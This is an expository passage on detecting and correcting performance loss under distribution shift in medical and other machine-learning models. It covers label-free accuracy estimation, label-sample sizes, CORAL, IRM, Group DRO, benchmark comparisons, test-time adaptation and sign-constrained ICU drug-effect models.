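A large change in a model's inputs can be a misleading sign that its performance has dropped, though many monitoring systems rely on it. Guan and Zhou (2026) show why in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*. They tested PathGen-CLIP, a model trained on 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and text, on the Camelyon17 slides, which were not part of its training data. Slides from three hospitals served as the reference, and slides from the fourth and fifth hospitals represented the new sites.

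By two common measures of distance, the shift at each of the two new hospitals, the fourth and fifth, was about 25 times the normal variation between samples from the reference hospitals. By the Mahalanobis distance, it was about 130 times the normal variation at the fourth hospital and 270 times at the fifth. But the model's AUC fell by about 0.25 at the fourth hospital and rose slightly, by 0.03 to 0.06, at the fifth, even though the fifth had the larger shift by the Mahalanobis distance.

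By contrast, the models that Koh and colleagues trained on the same three reference hospitals were more accurate at the fourth hospital than at the fifth. The same change in the slides can therefore harm one model and not another, so no measure of the inputs alone could have correctly predicted the effect on both.

Guan and Zhou suggest also monitoring how far the model's predictions are from an even split. For a task with two classes, their index is

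$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - 0.5|$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of a tumour in patch $i$. The index fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the fourth hospital and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the fifth, matching the changes in AUC. The researchers repeated the test on 20 batches of patches from each hospital, but these are still only two hospitals. The index would also miss confident mistakes like those on CelebA.

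Out-of-distribution detectors have a related weakness. Li and colleagues argue that the usual methods measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, or how uncertain the model is about the input's label, rather than whether the input comes from a different distribution.

Neither quantity is a reliable sign of a new distribution. A network trained only to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart does not need to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. When Li and colleagues used such a network's features to detect pictures of dogs, the AUC was 0.537, barely better than chance. A model can also be very uncertain about an ambiguous picture from the training distribution.

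This argument is less damaging to methods such as ATC, which use uncertainty to estimate errors rather than to identify where an input came from. A hospital that wants to know how many mistakes to expect should care more about an ambiguous scan from a familiar machine than about an easy one from a new machine. Evidence of a shift is still a good reason to check a model's performance, but it does not measure the loss.

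### Incomplete labels and faulty data

Estimating target accuracy is harder still when some source labels are missing too. Hospitals record many outcomes only for patients whose doctors ordered a particular test, and these patients tend to differ from the rest. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) corrects for both this selection and covariate shift.

Let $L$ be the model's loss on a patient, meaning the size of its error. Let $D$ be 1 if the patient's outcome is on record and 0 if it isn't, and let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that a source patient with features $x$ has a recorded outcome. With $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ for the source and target populations as before, the average loss on the target population is

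$$\mathbb{E}_p\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \cdot \frac{D}{\pi(x)} \cdot L\right]$$

The first factor is the usual importance weight. The second makes each tested patient stand in for similar patients who were not tested. If older patients are twice as common at the target hospital as at the source hospital, and a quarter of the source hospital's older patients were tested, each tested older patient gets a weight of 2 × 4 = 8.

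Large weights make this estimate unstable, so Ulichney and Coston also train a model to predict the loss from a patient's features. They average its predictions over the unlabelled target patients, then use the weighted source patients to correct its errors. The remaining bias depends on the error in the loss model multiplied by the error in the weights, so it is small if both are fairly accurate.

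They tested the method on intensive-care records from eICU, using one hospital as the source and three others with different patient groups as targets. In one experiment, they simulated the outcomes to know the true loss. Their method had the least bias at all three target hospitals. It had less of an advantage in typical error, since a method that corrected only for covariate shift did about as well at one hospital and one that corrected only for missing labels did about as well at another.

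A second experiment used real laboratory results. For predictions of high BNP, a sign of heart trouble, the new method's estimate of the error at two of the hospitals was much larger than the estimate from the source data. The true error is unknown because untested patients have no result, so this experiment can't show which estimate is better.

The method assumes that the recorded features explain why some patients had the test and others didn't. This is doubtful here, because the features were demographics, admission details and unit type. A doctor may order a heart test because a patient looks unwell in a way that none of these capture. In simulations, all the estimators became more biased as such a hidden factor grew stronger, or as the relation between features and outcome changed.

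Faults in data processing also complicate these estimates. As described earlier, importance weighting worked well when a music service's subscribers really became less active but failed when a database fault only made them look inactive. Leest and colleagues found the reverse for optimal transport, which pairs new cases with similar labelled ones and uses their labels. Its estimate of the F1 score was off by 0.05 after the fault and by 0.41 after the real change. When both happened at once, importance weighting was off by 0.11, optimal transport by 0.36, and assuming no change by only 0.06.

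They solve this by reproducing the fault in the old, labelled data. If 60% of ages are missing from the new data, for example, they delete ages from the old data until 60% are missing there too, and fill the gaps as the live system does. They then reweight the old cases to match the new population, using only features that the fault did not affect, and measure the model's performance on the reweighted data.

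With simulated missing data, this method reduced the average error in estimated accuracy on the TableShift tasks to 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting and 3.4 for assuming no change. On the subscriber data, the errors were 3.0, 4.9 and 13.5 points. But assuming no change gave slightly better estimates of the F1 score for loan defaults with missing data.

The method also depends on knowing which faults occurred, and it can account only for population changes that show up in the unaffected features. In a 12-week illustration with the subscriber data, it missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of people who cancelled nearly doubled. The drop also occurred without the simulated faults, and its cause is unknown. Each week's true labels arrived only 37 days later.

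### How many labels a direct estimate needs

The alternative is to label a random sample of target cases and count how many the model gets right. Garg and colleagues call this the straightforward approach but consider it too expensive and slow, especially when the population keeps changing. That may be true for retraining a model, but measuring accuracy takes far fewer labels.

If the true accuracy is $A$ and the sample has $n$ independent cases, the standard error of the estimate is

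$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Rearranging the formula gives the number of labels needed for a margin of error $m$:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,A(1-A)}{m^2}$$

| Labelled cases | Margin if accuracy is 80% | Margin if accuracy is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11.1 points | ±6.0 points |
| 100 | ±7.8 | ±4.3 |
| 250 | ±5.0 | ±2.7 |
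| 1,000 | ±2.5 | ±1.4 |
| 5,000 | ±1.1 | ±0.6 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. The formula is rough for small samples, particularly when accuracy is close to 100%.

With a true accuracy of 80%, a direct estimate from $n$ random labels has an average error of about $0.32/\sqrt{n}$. A label-free estimator that is off by 12 points on average, as ATC was on Camelyon17, is therefore about as accurate as seven random labels. One that is off by 1.5 points, as ATC was on FMoW, is about as accurate as 450. A hospital can't know in advance how large the label-free estimator's error will be, whereas the error of a random sample is predictable.

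The sample has to be random, so it can't consist only of patients whose doctors ordered a test. The cases also have to be independent. Suppose a hospital labels 1,000 patches from ten slides, 100 from each, and the correlation between the model's errors on patches from the same slide is 0.1. The effective sample size is then $1{,}000/(1 + 99 \times 0.1)$, or about 92, and the margin at 80% accuracy grows from 2.5 points to 8.2. Labelling fewer patches from each of more slides would be a better use of the pathologist's time.

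Choosing between two models can take even fewer labels, because cases on which they give the same answer don't affect the difference in their accuracy. If the models disagree on 40 of 400 randomly chosen scans, a doctor needs to label only those 40. If one model is right on 28 of them and the other on 12, the first is ahead by 16 correct answers in 400, or 4 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

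## Training and adapting models for new populations

When a model does badly at a new hospital, its developers can try to train a better one. Standard training pools the data from all the source hospitals and ignores which hospital each example came from. Researchers have long hoped to do better by using those hospital labels to find patterns that also hold at a new hospital.

### What CORAL, invariant risk minimization and Group DRO optimise

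CORAL, short for correlation alignment, tries to make data from different domains look alike inside a neural network. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, start from the features that a network computes for each image, a list of $d$ numbers. The covariance matrix of a domain records how much each feature varies there and how each pair of features varies together. If $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the matrices for two domains, the CORAL loss is

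$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_S - C_T\|_F^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The network minimises its usual classification loss plus a multiple of this one. It needs both, because mapping every image to the same point would make the CORAL loss zero and leave nothing to classify with.

Sun and Saenko designed CORAL for developers who have unlabelled images from the target population. On photographs of 31 kinds of office object from three sources, it raised average accuracy on the new source from 70.1% to 72.1%. Later comparisons test CORAL on a harder task, without images from the target population. Researchers use it to match the means and covariances of the training domains with each other, in the hope that the next domain will match too.

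CORAL assumes that good features have the same distribution everywhere, which is often false. Suppose half of hospital A's patients and 5% of hospital B's have a disease, and one feature is 1 for every sick patient and 0 for every healthy one. This feature predicts the disease perfectly, but its mean is 0.5 at A and 0.05 at B, so CORAL penalises the network for computing it. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) also acknowledges that covariances may miss more complex differences between domains.

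Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, also object to matching feature distributions. Their method, IRM, lets the distribution of the features vary and looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same. Their example is a network that learns to recognise cows by green pasture. The share of cows photographed on pasture might be 80% in one country and 90% in another, but a cow's shape has the same relation to the label in both.

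Let $\Phi$ be the part of the model that computes features, $w$ the classifier that uses them, and $R_e$ the average loss in training domain $e$. IRM looks for features on which one classifier is the best possible in every domain:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

This is hard to solve because each constraint is an optimisation problem of its own. The practical version lets $\Phi$ produce the prediction directly, multiplies it by a dummy factor $w = 1$, and adds a penalty:

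$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial R_e(w\,\Phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

The derivative is zero in a domain if making all the predictions there slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss. A large $\lambda$ therefore favours predictions with the right scale in every domain.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a cause $X_1$, an outcome $Y$ and a consequence $X_2$. In each domain, $X_1$ has variance $v$, $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $v$, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The two training domains have $v = 10$ and $v = 20$. In both domains, the best prediction from $X_1$ alone is $X_1$ itself. The best prediction from $X_2$ alone is $X_2$ times $v/(v + \tfrac12)$, which is 0.952 in the first domain and 0.976 in the second. No single multiple of $X_2$ makes both derivatives zero, so the penalty pushes the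 model towards $X_1$.

A model trained in the standard way would rely almost entirely on $X_2$, because predicting the outcome from $X_2$ gives a mean squared error of about 1, compared with 10 or 20 from $X_1$. That model can fail badly if $X_2$ no longer predicts the outcome in a new domain. The IRM model protects against this failure, but it is much less accurate than the standard model in domains where $X_2$ still predicts the outcome.

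*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) formally states the main assumption of invariant risk minimization (IRM), which is that some set of features exists for which the average label, given those features, is the same in all domains, including unseen ones. The relationship between the shortcut and the label must also differ across the training domains. If the training data came from two countries and 80% of cows stood on pasture in both, IRM could not identify pasture as a shortcut.

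Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) minimises the loss in whichever group has the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g R_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $R_g$ for its average loss in group $g$. In practice, training gives more weight to groups with larger errors. The method assumes that the new population is some mixture of the training groups. The earlier model errs on 4% of cases from hospital A and 12% from hospital B. If Group DRO brought both rates to 7%, the error in a population with 90% of its cases from B would fall from 11.2% to 7%, but in one with 90% from A it would rise from 4.8% to 7%.

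The guarantee does not extend to new kinds of data. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, a solution to this kind of problem is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training losses. In their example, minimising any such average produces a model that relies on $X_2$, so a model trained with Group DRO would rely on it too.

### Early comparisons with standard training

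By 2020, researchers had published dozens of such methods, often tested with different networks and tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods, including standard training, in its DomainBed benchmark. Each method got the same network, the same altered copies of the images and 20 random choices of settings for each test domain. The researchers repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

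The table shows some of the average accuracies over seven image datasets, and the accuracies on one of the seven, Colored MNIST. In that dataset, the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label, but the relation changes between domains.

| Method | All datasets, tuned on training domains | All datasets, tuned on target labels | Colored MNIST, tuned on training domains | Colored MNIST, tuned on target labels |
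|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 67.0 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 61.2 |

No method beat standard training's average accuracy by more than one point, whichever way the researchers tuned the models. Standard training also beat the best published results on several datasets, including Office-Home, where it scored 67.5% against 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning. They add that other methods might also improve with the same care.

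The results in the Colored MNIST columns partly explain the earlier enthusiasm for IRM. It was almost 12 points more accurate than standard training when the researchers chose its settings using labels from the target domain. Without those labels, both methods were close to chance, which is 50%. IRM could ignore colour with the right settings, but the researchers could not identify those settings from the training domains alone.

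Koh and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the *WILDS* datasets in 2021. The table uses the same measures as the earlier table for these datasets, and higher values are always better.

| Dataset | Standard training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: new cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17: new hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1: new batches | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
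| OGB-MolPCBA: new scaffolds | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat: new countries | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| CivilComments: demographic groups | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW: later years | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap: new countries | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon: new reviewers | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150: new codebases | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Outside CivilComments, the only improvement on standard training was CORAL's small gain on iWildCam. Some results were much worse than standard training. IRM correctly identified the genetic treatment of cells in new batches only 8.2% of the time, compared with 29.9% for standard training. The ranking of the methods on Camelyon17 is less certain, because accuracy had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points between training runs.

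On CivilComments, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%, which was still 22 points below the standard model's average accuracy. CORAL and IRM also did well, but Koh and colleagues explain that their versions of these methods drew more examples from the minority group, and that this produced the gains rather than the methods' penalties.

Subpopulation shift is the easier case because the training data contain labelled examples from every group in the test set. If a model often misjudges comments that mention a small religious group, its developers can see this during training and give those comments more weight. They can't do this for a hospital that supplied no data. On Camelyon17, Group DRO improves the tumour detector at the one of the three training hospitals where it performs worst. This helps at a new hospital only if the detector has similar problems there.

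### A clinical comparison

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues tested standard training and seven alternatives on medical data in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021). One task was to predict deaths among 30,680 intensive-care patients, with training data from three American regions and test data from the South. Standard training had an AUC of 0.879 in the South, compared with 0.852 for a model trained only on southern patients. The move to a new region had not reduced performance, so the other methods had no loss to correct. In this setting, strengthening the penalties of methods such as IRM lowered performance.

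Models trained on American chest X-rays performed worse on Spanish ones than a model trained on Spanish images. Across eight findings, the Spanish-trained model had an AUC of 0.894, compared with 0.862 for standard training on American images and 0.794 to 0.857 for alternative training methods. For pneumonia alone, one of the alternatives, CORAL, had a higher AUC than standard training (0.756 compared with 0.718), but the difference could be due to chance, since the standard model's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.053 between repetitions.

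The researchers also gave the intensive-care models an artificial shortcut, a copy of the correct answer with some errors. The copy was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions and for 90% in the South. Models trained the standard way relied on it and got an AUC of 0.305, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. The best alternative training method got only 0.400.

Choosing better data for tuning helped much more. When Zhang and colleagues tuned the models on a separate group of hospitals where the copy was wrong half the time, the AUC rose to 0.678 with standard training and 0.733 with IRM. Developers who can get labelled data from one hospital outside the training set may therefore gain more by using it to choose between models than by adopting a new training method. Even 0.733 was well below the AUC of about 0.87 for a model trained without the shortcut.

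### Pretraining and varied data

Pretraining on a large, varied dataset has a better record than these training methods, but its effect depends on the shift. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet changed the linear relationship between accuracy on the old and new populations for wildlife models. For satellite-image models the relationship stayed the same, so accuracy on the new population changed only as much as accuracy on the old one predicted.

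In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), Rusak, Schneider and colleagues tested image classifiers on several styles of picture and found a similar contrast. The table compares the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet with that of EfficientNet-L2, a much larger network that also learned from 300 million other images.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-L2 | Difference |
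|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 88.4 | 12.3 |
| Other photographs | 59.9 | 70.8 | 10.9 |
| Clip art | 24.0 | 55.0 | 31.0 |
| Quick drawings | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The larger network's lead was about the same on other photographs as on ImageNet, but far greater on clip art, plausibly because the 300 million images included more styles. Neither network could recognise quick drawings. The networks differ in size and design as well as in data, so this comparison can't show that the variety of styles caused the larger lead on clip art.

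CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions, loses much less accuracy on new collections of photographs than its ImageNet accuracy would predict. It differs from earlier models in the amount and source of its training data, the use of text in training and in testing, and the training objective. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang and colleagues (2022) designed experiments to separate these possible causes.

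Fang and colleagues collected the original captions of several hundred thousand ImageNet photographs and trained models on them using CLIP's method. These models were no more robust than ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so captions and CLIP's objective are not enough to produce robustness. Models trained without text on a more varied collection of web photographs were more robust. Fang and colleagues conclude that the variety of the training data is the main cause and that the other factors contribute little. This is good evidence for photographs of everyday objects. Training on more varied data is less promising for a rare disease, because nobody has a huge and varied collection to train on.

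### Current pathology models

Large pretrained pathology models seem to be more robust when trained on more data. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites an evaluation of 20 such models by Kömen and colleagues, in which the amount of training data correlated with robustness (0.69). Standardising the stain colours and correcting the representations for each hospital did not remove the drops in performance between hospitals, even when the two methods were combined.

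Small models can also be robust. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes H0-mini, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, which was less sensitive to changes in stain and scanner than larger models.

Developers can also train an existing model to ignore the laboratory. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* describes a method called SPECTRA, which uses slices of 46 types of human tissue. Laboratories stained neighbouring slices in 13 ways and scanned each with seven machines, so the same spot exists in 91 versions. In each step, the model sees 900 spots under two of these conditions. For a given spot under the first condition, it must pick out the same spot from all 900 under the second. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between spot $i$ under the first condition and spot $j$ under the second, the basic loss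 for spot $i$ is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{900} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau = 0.07$ controls how strongly the closest wrong answers count. All 900 candidates share one stain and one scanner, so recognising the laboratory does not help. The model has to use the tissue. Training adjusts less than 5% as many parameters as the original model has, and it needs no diagnoses.

PathoROB, the benchmark described earlier, measures the result with a robustness index, $SO/(SO+OS)$. Among each patch's nearest neighbours, $SO$ counts those with the same tissue class from another centre, and $OS$ counts those with another class from the same centre. An index of 1 therefore means that no neighbour shares a patch's centre but not its tissue class. The last two columns of the table show how often a model found the same spot among 256 candidates after the stain changed, for conditions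 it had not trained on.

| Model | Index before | Index after | Same spot found before | Same spot found after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 70% | 90% |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 | 0.888 | 68% | 91% |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.907 | 76% | 91% |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.908 | 56% | 88% |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.906 | 83% | 92% |
| Virchow | 0.815 | 0.890 | 60% | 93% |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 70% | 90% |

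These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used PathoROB itself to decide when to stop training, and the stain test uses the same spots of tissue as the training data.

The index also improved far more than the diagnoses did. On the same benchmark, the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier changed by only −0.005 to +0.003. Average results on several outside tasks improved, but calibration worsened for several models. A large gain in the index may bring little benefit where hospital and diagnosis are not linked in the labelled data.

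*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) covers ten models and reports better robustness and average performance. According to the SPECTRA researchers, as of September 2026 the paper did not explain how the training worked, so other laboratories could not repeat it.

### Recalculating normalisation statistics

Once a new hospital has collected some scans, a model can adapt to them without labels. The simplest method applies to networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each feature inside the network:

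$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the feature's mean and variance in the training data, $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are parameters learned during training. Adaptation replaces $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ with values from the new hospital and leaves everything else unchanged.

Suppose a feature averages 10 at the old hospitals with a standard deviation of 2, and the new hospital's darker stain adds 4 to every value. A typical patch there has a value of 14, which normalizing with the old statistics converts to (14 − 10)/2 = 2, as if it were unusually high. Using the new mean of 14 gives the correct value of 0.

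The method works less well when a batch mixes sources. If half the patches come from a laboratory where the feature averages 10 and half from one where it averages 18, the pooled mean is 14 and the standard deviation is about 4.5. Typical patches from the two laboratories then get normalized values of −0.9 and +0.9, so the difference in stain remains.

Rusak and colleagues tested this on three of the *WILDS* datasets, together with two kinds of self-training. The numbers are accuracies in percent.

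| Method | Camelyon17, training hospitals | Camelyon17, new hospital | RxRx1 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.4 | 63.1 | 29.7 | 52.9 |
| New statistics only | 97.8 | 88.0 | 29.4 | 51.8 |
| Entropy minimisation | 97.6 | 91.6 | 29.4 | 52.2 |
| Robust pseudo-labels | 97.6 | 91.0 | 29.4 | 52.1 |

New statistics alone raised accuracy at the new hospital by 25 points on Camelyon17, but slightly lowered accuracy on RxRx1 and FMoW. Rusak and colleagues suggest this is because the Camelyon17 test images all come from one hospital, while the other two test sets mix many batches or regions, with few images from each. A hospital with several scanners might therefore get better results by calculating separate statistics for each scanner.

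The 25-point gain overstates what a hospital should expect. The researchers adapted a single network whose accuracy started at 63.1%, below the 70.3% average for this kind of model. New statistics also raised its accuracy on images from the training hospitals by 16 points, so much of the problem was not specific to the new hospital. The gain was only 2 points at another new hospital, which the researchers used for tuning.

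Camelyon17 also suits the method because half the patches in every set contain tumour. Tumour is usually much rarer in real slides. If a feature's mean is higher because more of the tissue is cancerous, recalculating the mean removes part of the signal.

### Self-training on unlabelled data

In self-training, a model learns from its own predictions on the new data. With pseudo-labels, it treats its most likely answer for each image as correct and trains on it. The robust version in the table uses a loss that limits the damage from wrong answers. Entropy minimisation instead adjusts the model to reduce

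$$-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of label $j$. This quantity is largest when the model is undecided and zero when it is certain, so the training makes the model more confident. Rusak and colleagues usually adjusted only $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

Pseudo-labelling, which trains a model on its own predictions, needs no human labels and no access to the original training data. This helps when a hospital can't share its patients' images. But the model must already be right fairly often. On clip art, pseudo-labelling raised EfficientNet-L2's accuracy from 55.0% to 62.1%. On pictures from infographics, accuracy fell from 22.1% to 5.7%, probably because most of the pseudo-labels were wrong.

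Training for too long can also ruin the model, so someone has to decide when to stop. For Camelyon17, Rusak and colleagues chose the stopping point using labelled images from a different new hospital. A hospital without such images would have to guess or use settings from another dataset.

Self-training also worsens calibration. On ImageNet photographs with artificial corruptions, it widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 2.3 to 10.6 points. This makes the label-free accuracy estimates described earlier less reliable, since many of them use the model's confidence, which self-training raises even for wrong answers. After adapting to the most severe corruptions, the models were also 4 to 6 points less accurate on the original photographs, so a hospital that adapts a model to new scanners should keep the old version for its old ones.

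Many newer models are transformers, which usually don't have batch normalisation statistics to recalculate, but they can still be adapted by self-training. Rusak and colleagues used self-training to reduce one transformer's error score on corrupted images from 62.3 to 43.5, and got the best results by adjusting all of its parameters.

### Fine-tuning on local labels

A few hundred labels from the new hospital can correct errors that unlabelled data cannot reveal, such as the wrong risk for patients with a particular finding. Suppose 30% of patients with the finding had the disease in the old data, but the true risk at the new hospital is 20%. Keeping the old figure gives an error of 10 points. An estimate from $n$ local patients with the finding has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8/n}$, which is 9 points for 20 patients and 4 points for 100. The local estimate is better on average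 with more than 16 such patients.

When few patients in the new population have labels, it is safer to adjust only a small part of the model. A few hundred labels can be enough to choose a threshold, recalibrate the probabilities or retrain the last layer. Retraining millions of parameters on so few patients would give the model many ways to fit chance patterns in their data. If only the frequency of the disease has changed, correcting for the new base rate is enough.

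Adding local training data can improve a model substantially, but it doesn't always. In the experiments described earlier, adding one local slide raised accuracy on Camelyon17 by about 12 points. Adding 500 local patients improved two sepsis models but made a third slightly worse. A model trained on local data can also learn the hospital's labelling habits.

The hospital therefore has to keep some labels for testing. With 300 in total, it might train on 200 and test on 100. That test would probably detect a gain of 12 points, like the one on Camelyon17, but not a gain of 3 points. Rotating which 100 patients are in the test set makes better use of the labels.

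### Building in known drug effects

Developers sometimes know which relations will hold at a new hospital and can build them into the model. Xu, Konz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* for models that predict how an intensive-care patient's vital signs will respond to treatment.

Models trained on hospital records easily learn the effect of a drug backwards. Doctors give vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, to patients whose pressure is falling. A model can therefore associate the drug with low pressure and predict that a higher dose will lower the pressure. The error may go unnoticed while doctors prescribe as before, but it becomes harmful when the model moves to a unit where doctors prescribe differently.

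Xu and colleagues' model, PhysioWorld, makes each prediction twice, once with the recorded doses and once with the doses set to zero. The difference, $\Delta$, is its estimate of what the drugs did. The researchers wrote 70 rules for 28 drugs, each giving only the direction of an effect on one vital sign. If the rule's direction is $\sigma$ (+1 for a rise, −1 for a fall), the model replaces $\Delta$ with

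$$\sigma \max(\sigma\Delta,\, 0)$$

As a simplified example, suppose the model predicts a blood pressure of 68 with a vasopressor and 71 without it. Vasopressors raise blood pressure, so the estimated effect of −3 has the wrong sign. The model replaces it with 0 and predicts 71. An estimate of +5 would stay unchanged. The rules set only the direction of the effect, and the model learns its size from the data. When two drugs have opposite effects, the model applies no rule. PhysioWorld makes the correction in its internal representation, so its final predictions can still occasionally have the wrong direction.

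The table shows typical errors on MIMIC-IV, averaged over nine vital signs. In the last three columns, the model was trained on one group of patients and tested on another that differed in age or in the dose of a type of drug.

| Method | No shift | Age | Vasopressor dose | Sedative dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change since the last measurement | 10.57 | 10.86 | 10.83 | 10.91 |
| Causal Transformer | 9.08 | 9.72 | 10.45 | 10.28 |
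| IRM | 9.31 | 10.75 | 12.35 | 12.10 |
| CORAL | 10.21 | 10.35 | 11.20 | 10.95 |
| PhysioWorld's network without rules | 7.95 | 9.34 | 11.15 | 11.60 |
| The same network, rules applied to its output | 7.92 | 8.55 | 9.65 | 9.38 |
| PhysioWorld | 7.95 | 8.41 | 9.42 | 9.21 |

When doses changed, IRM and CORAL did worse than assuming the patient's vital signs would stay the same. PhysioWorld's error was 8–12% lower than the best outside method's in each of the five shifts tested. For vasopressors, applying the rules only to the network's final output lowered the error from 11.15 to 9.65, and the full method lowered it to 9.42.

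Further tests by Xu and colleagues confirm that the medical knowledge matters. They measured skill as the fraction by which a model reduces error compared with predicting no change. Skill was 0.198 with the correct rules, 0.053 with none and −0.058 with every rule reversed. Directions estimated from the training records alone were no substitute, as only 48% agreed with pharmacology and skill was 0.005. Removing the double prediction lowered the full method's skill to about 0.08, and removing the correction of wrong directions lowered it to about 0.11.

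The first column is not a fair baseline for the size of the loss, because its models trained on all the data and the others trained on smaller groups. Each test also used only one collection of patients. The same rules helped in five collections, including one of surgical patients in Seoul, so the benefit was not limited to a single collection, but the study does not show how well a model trained in one hospital would work in another.
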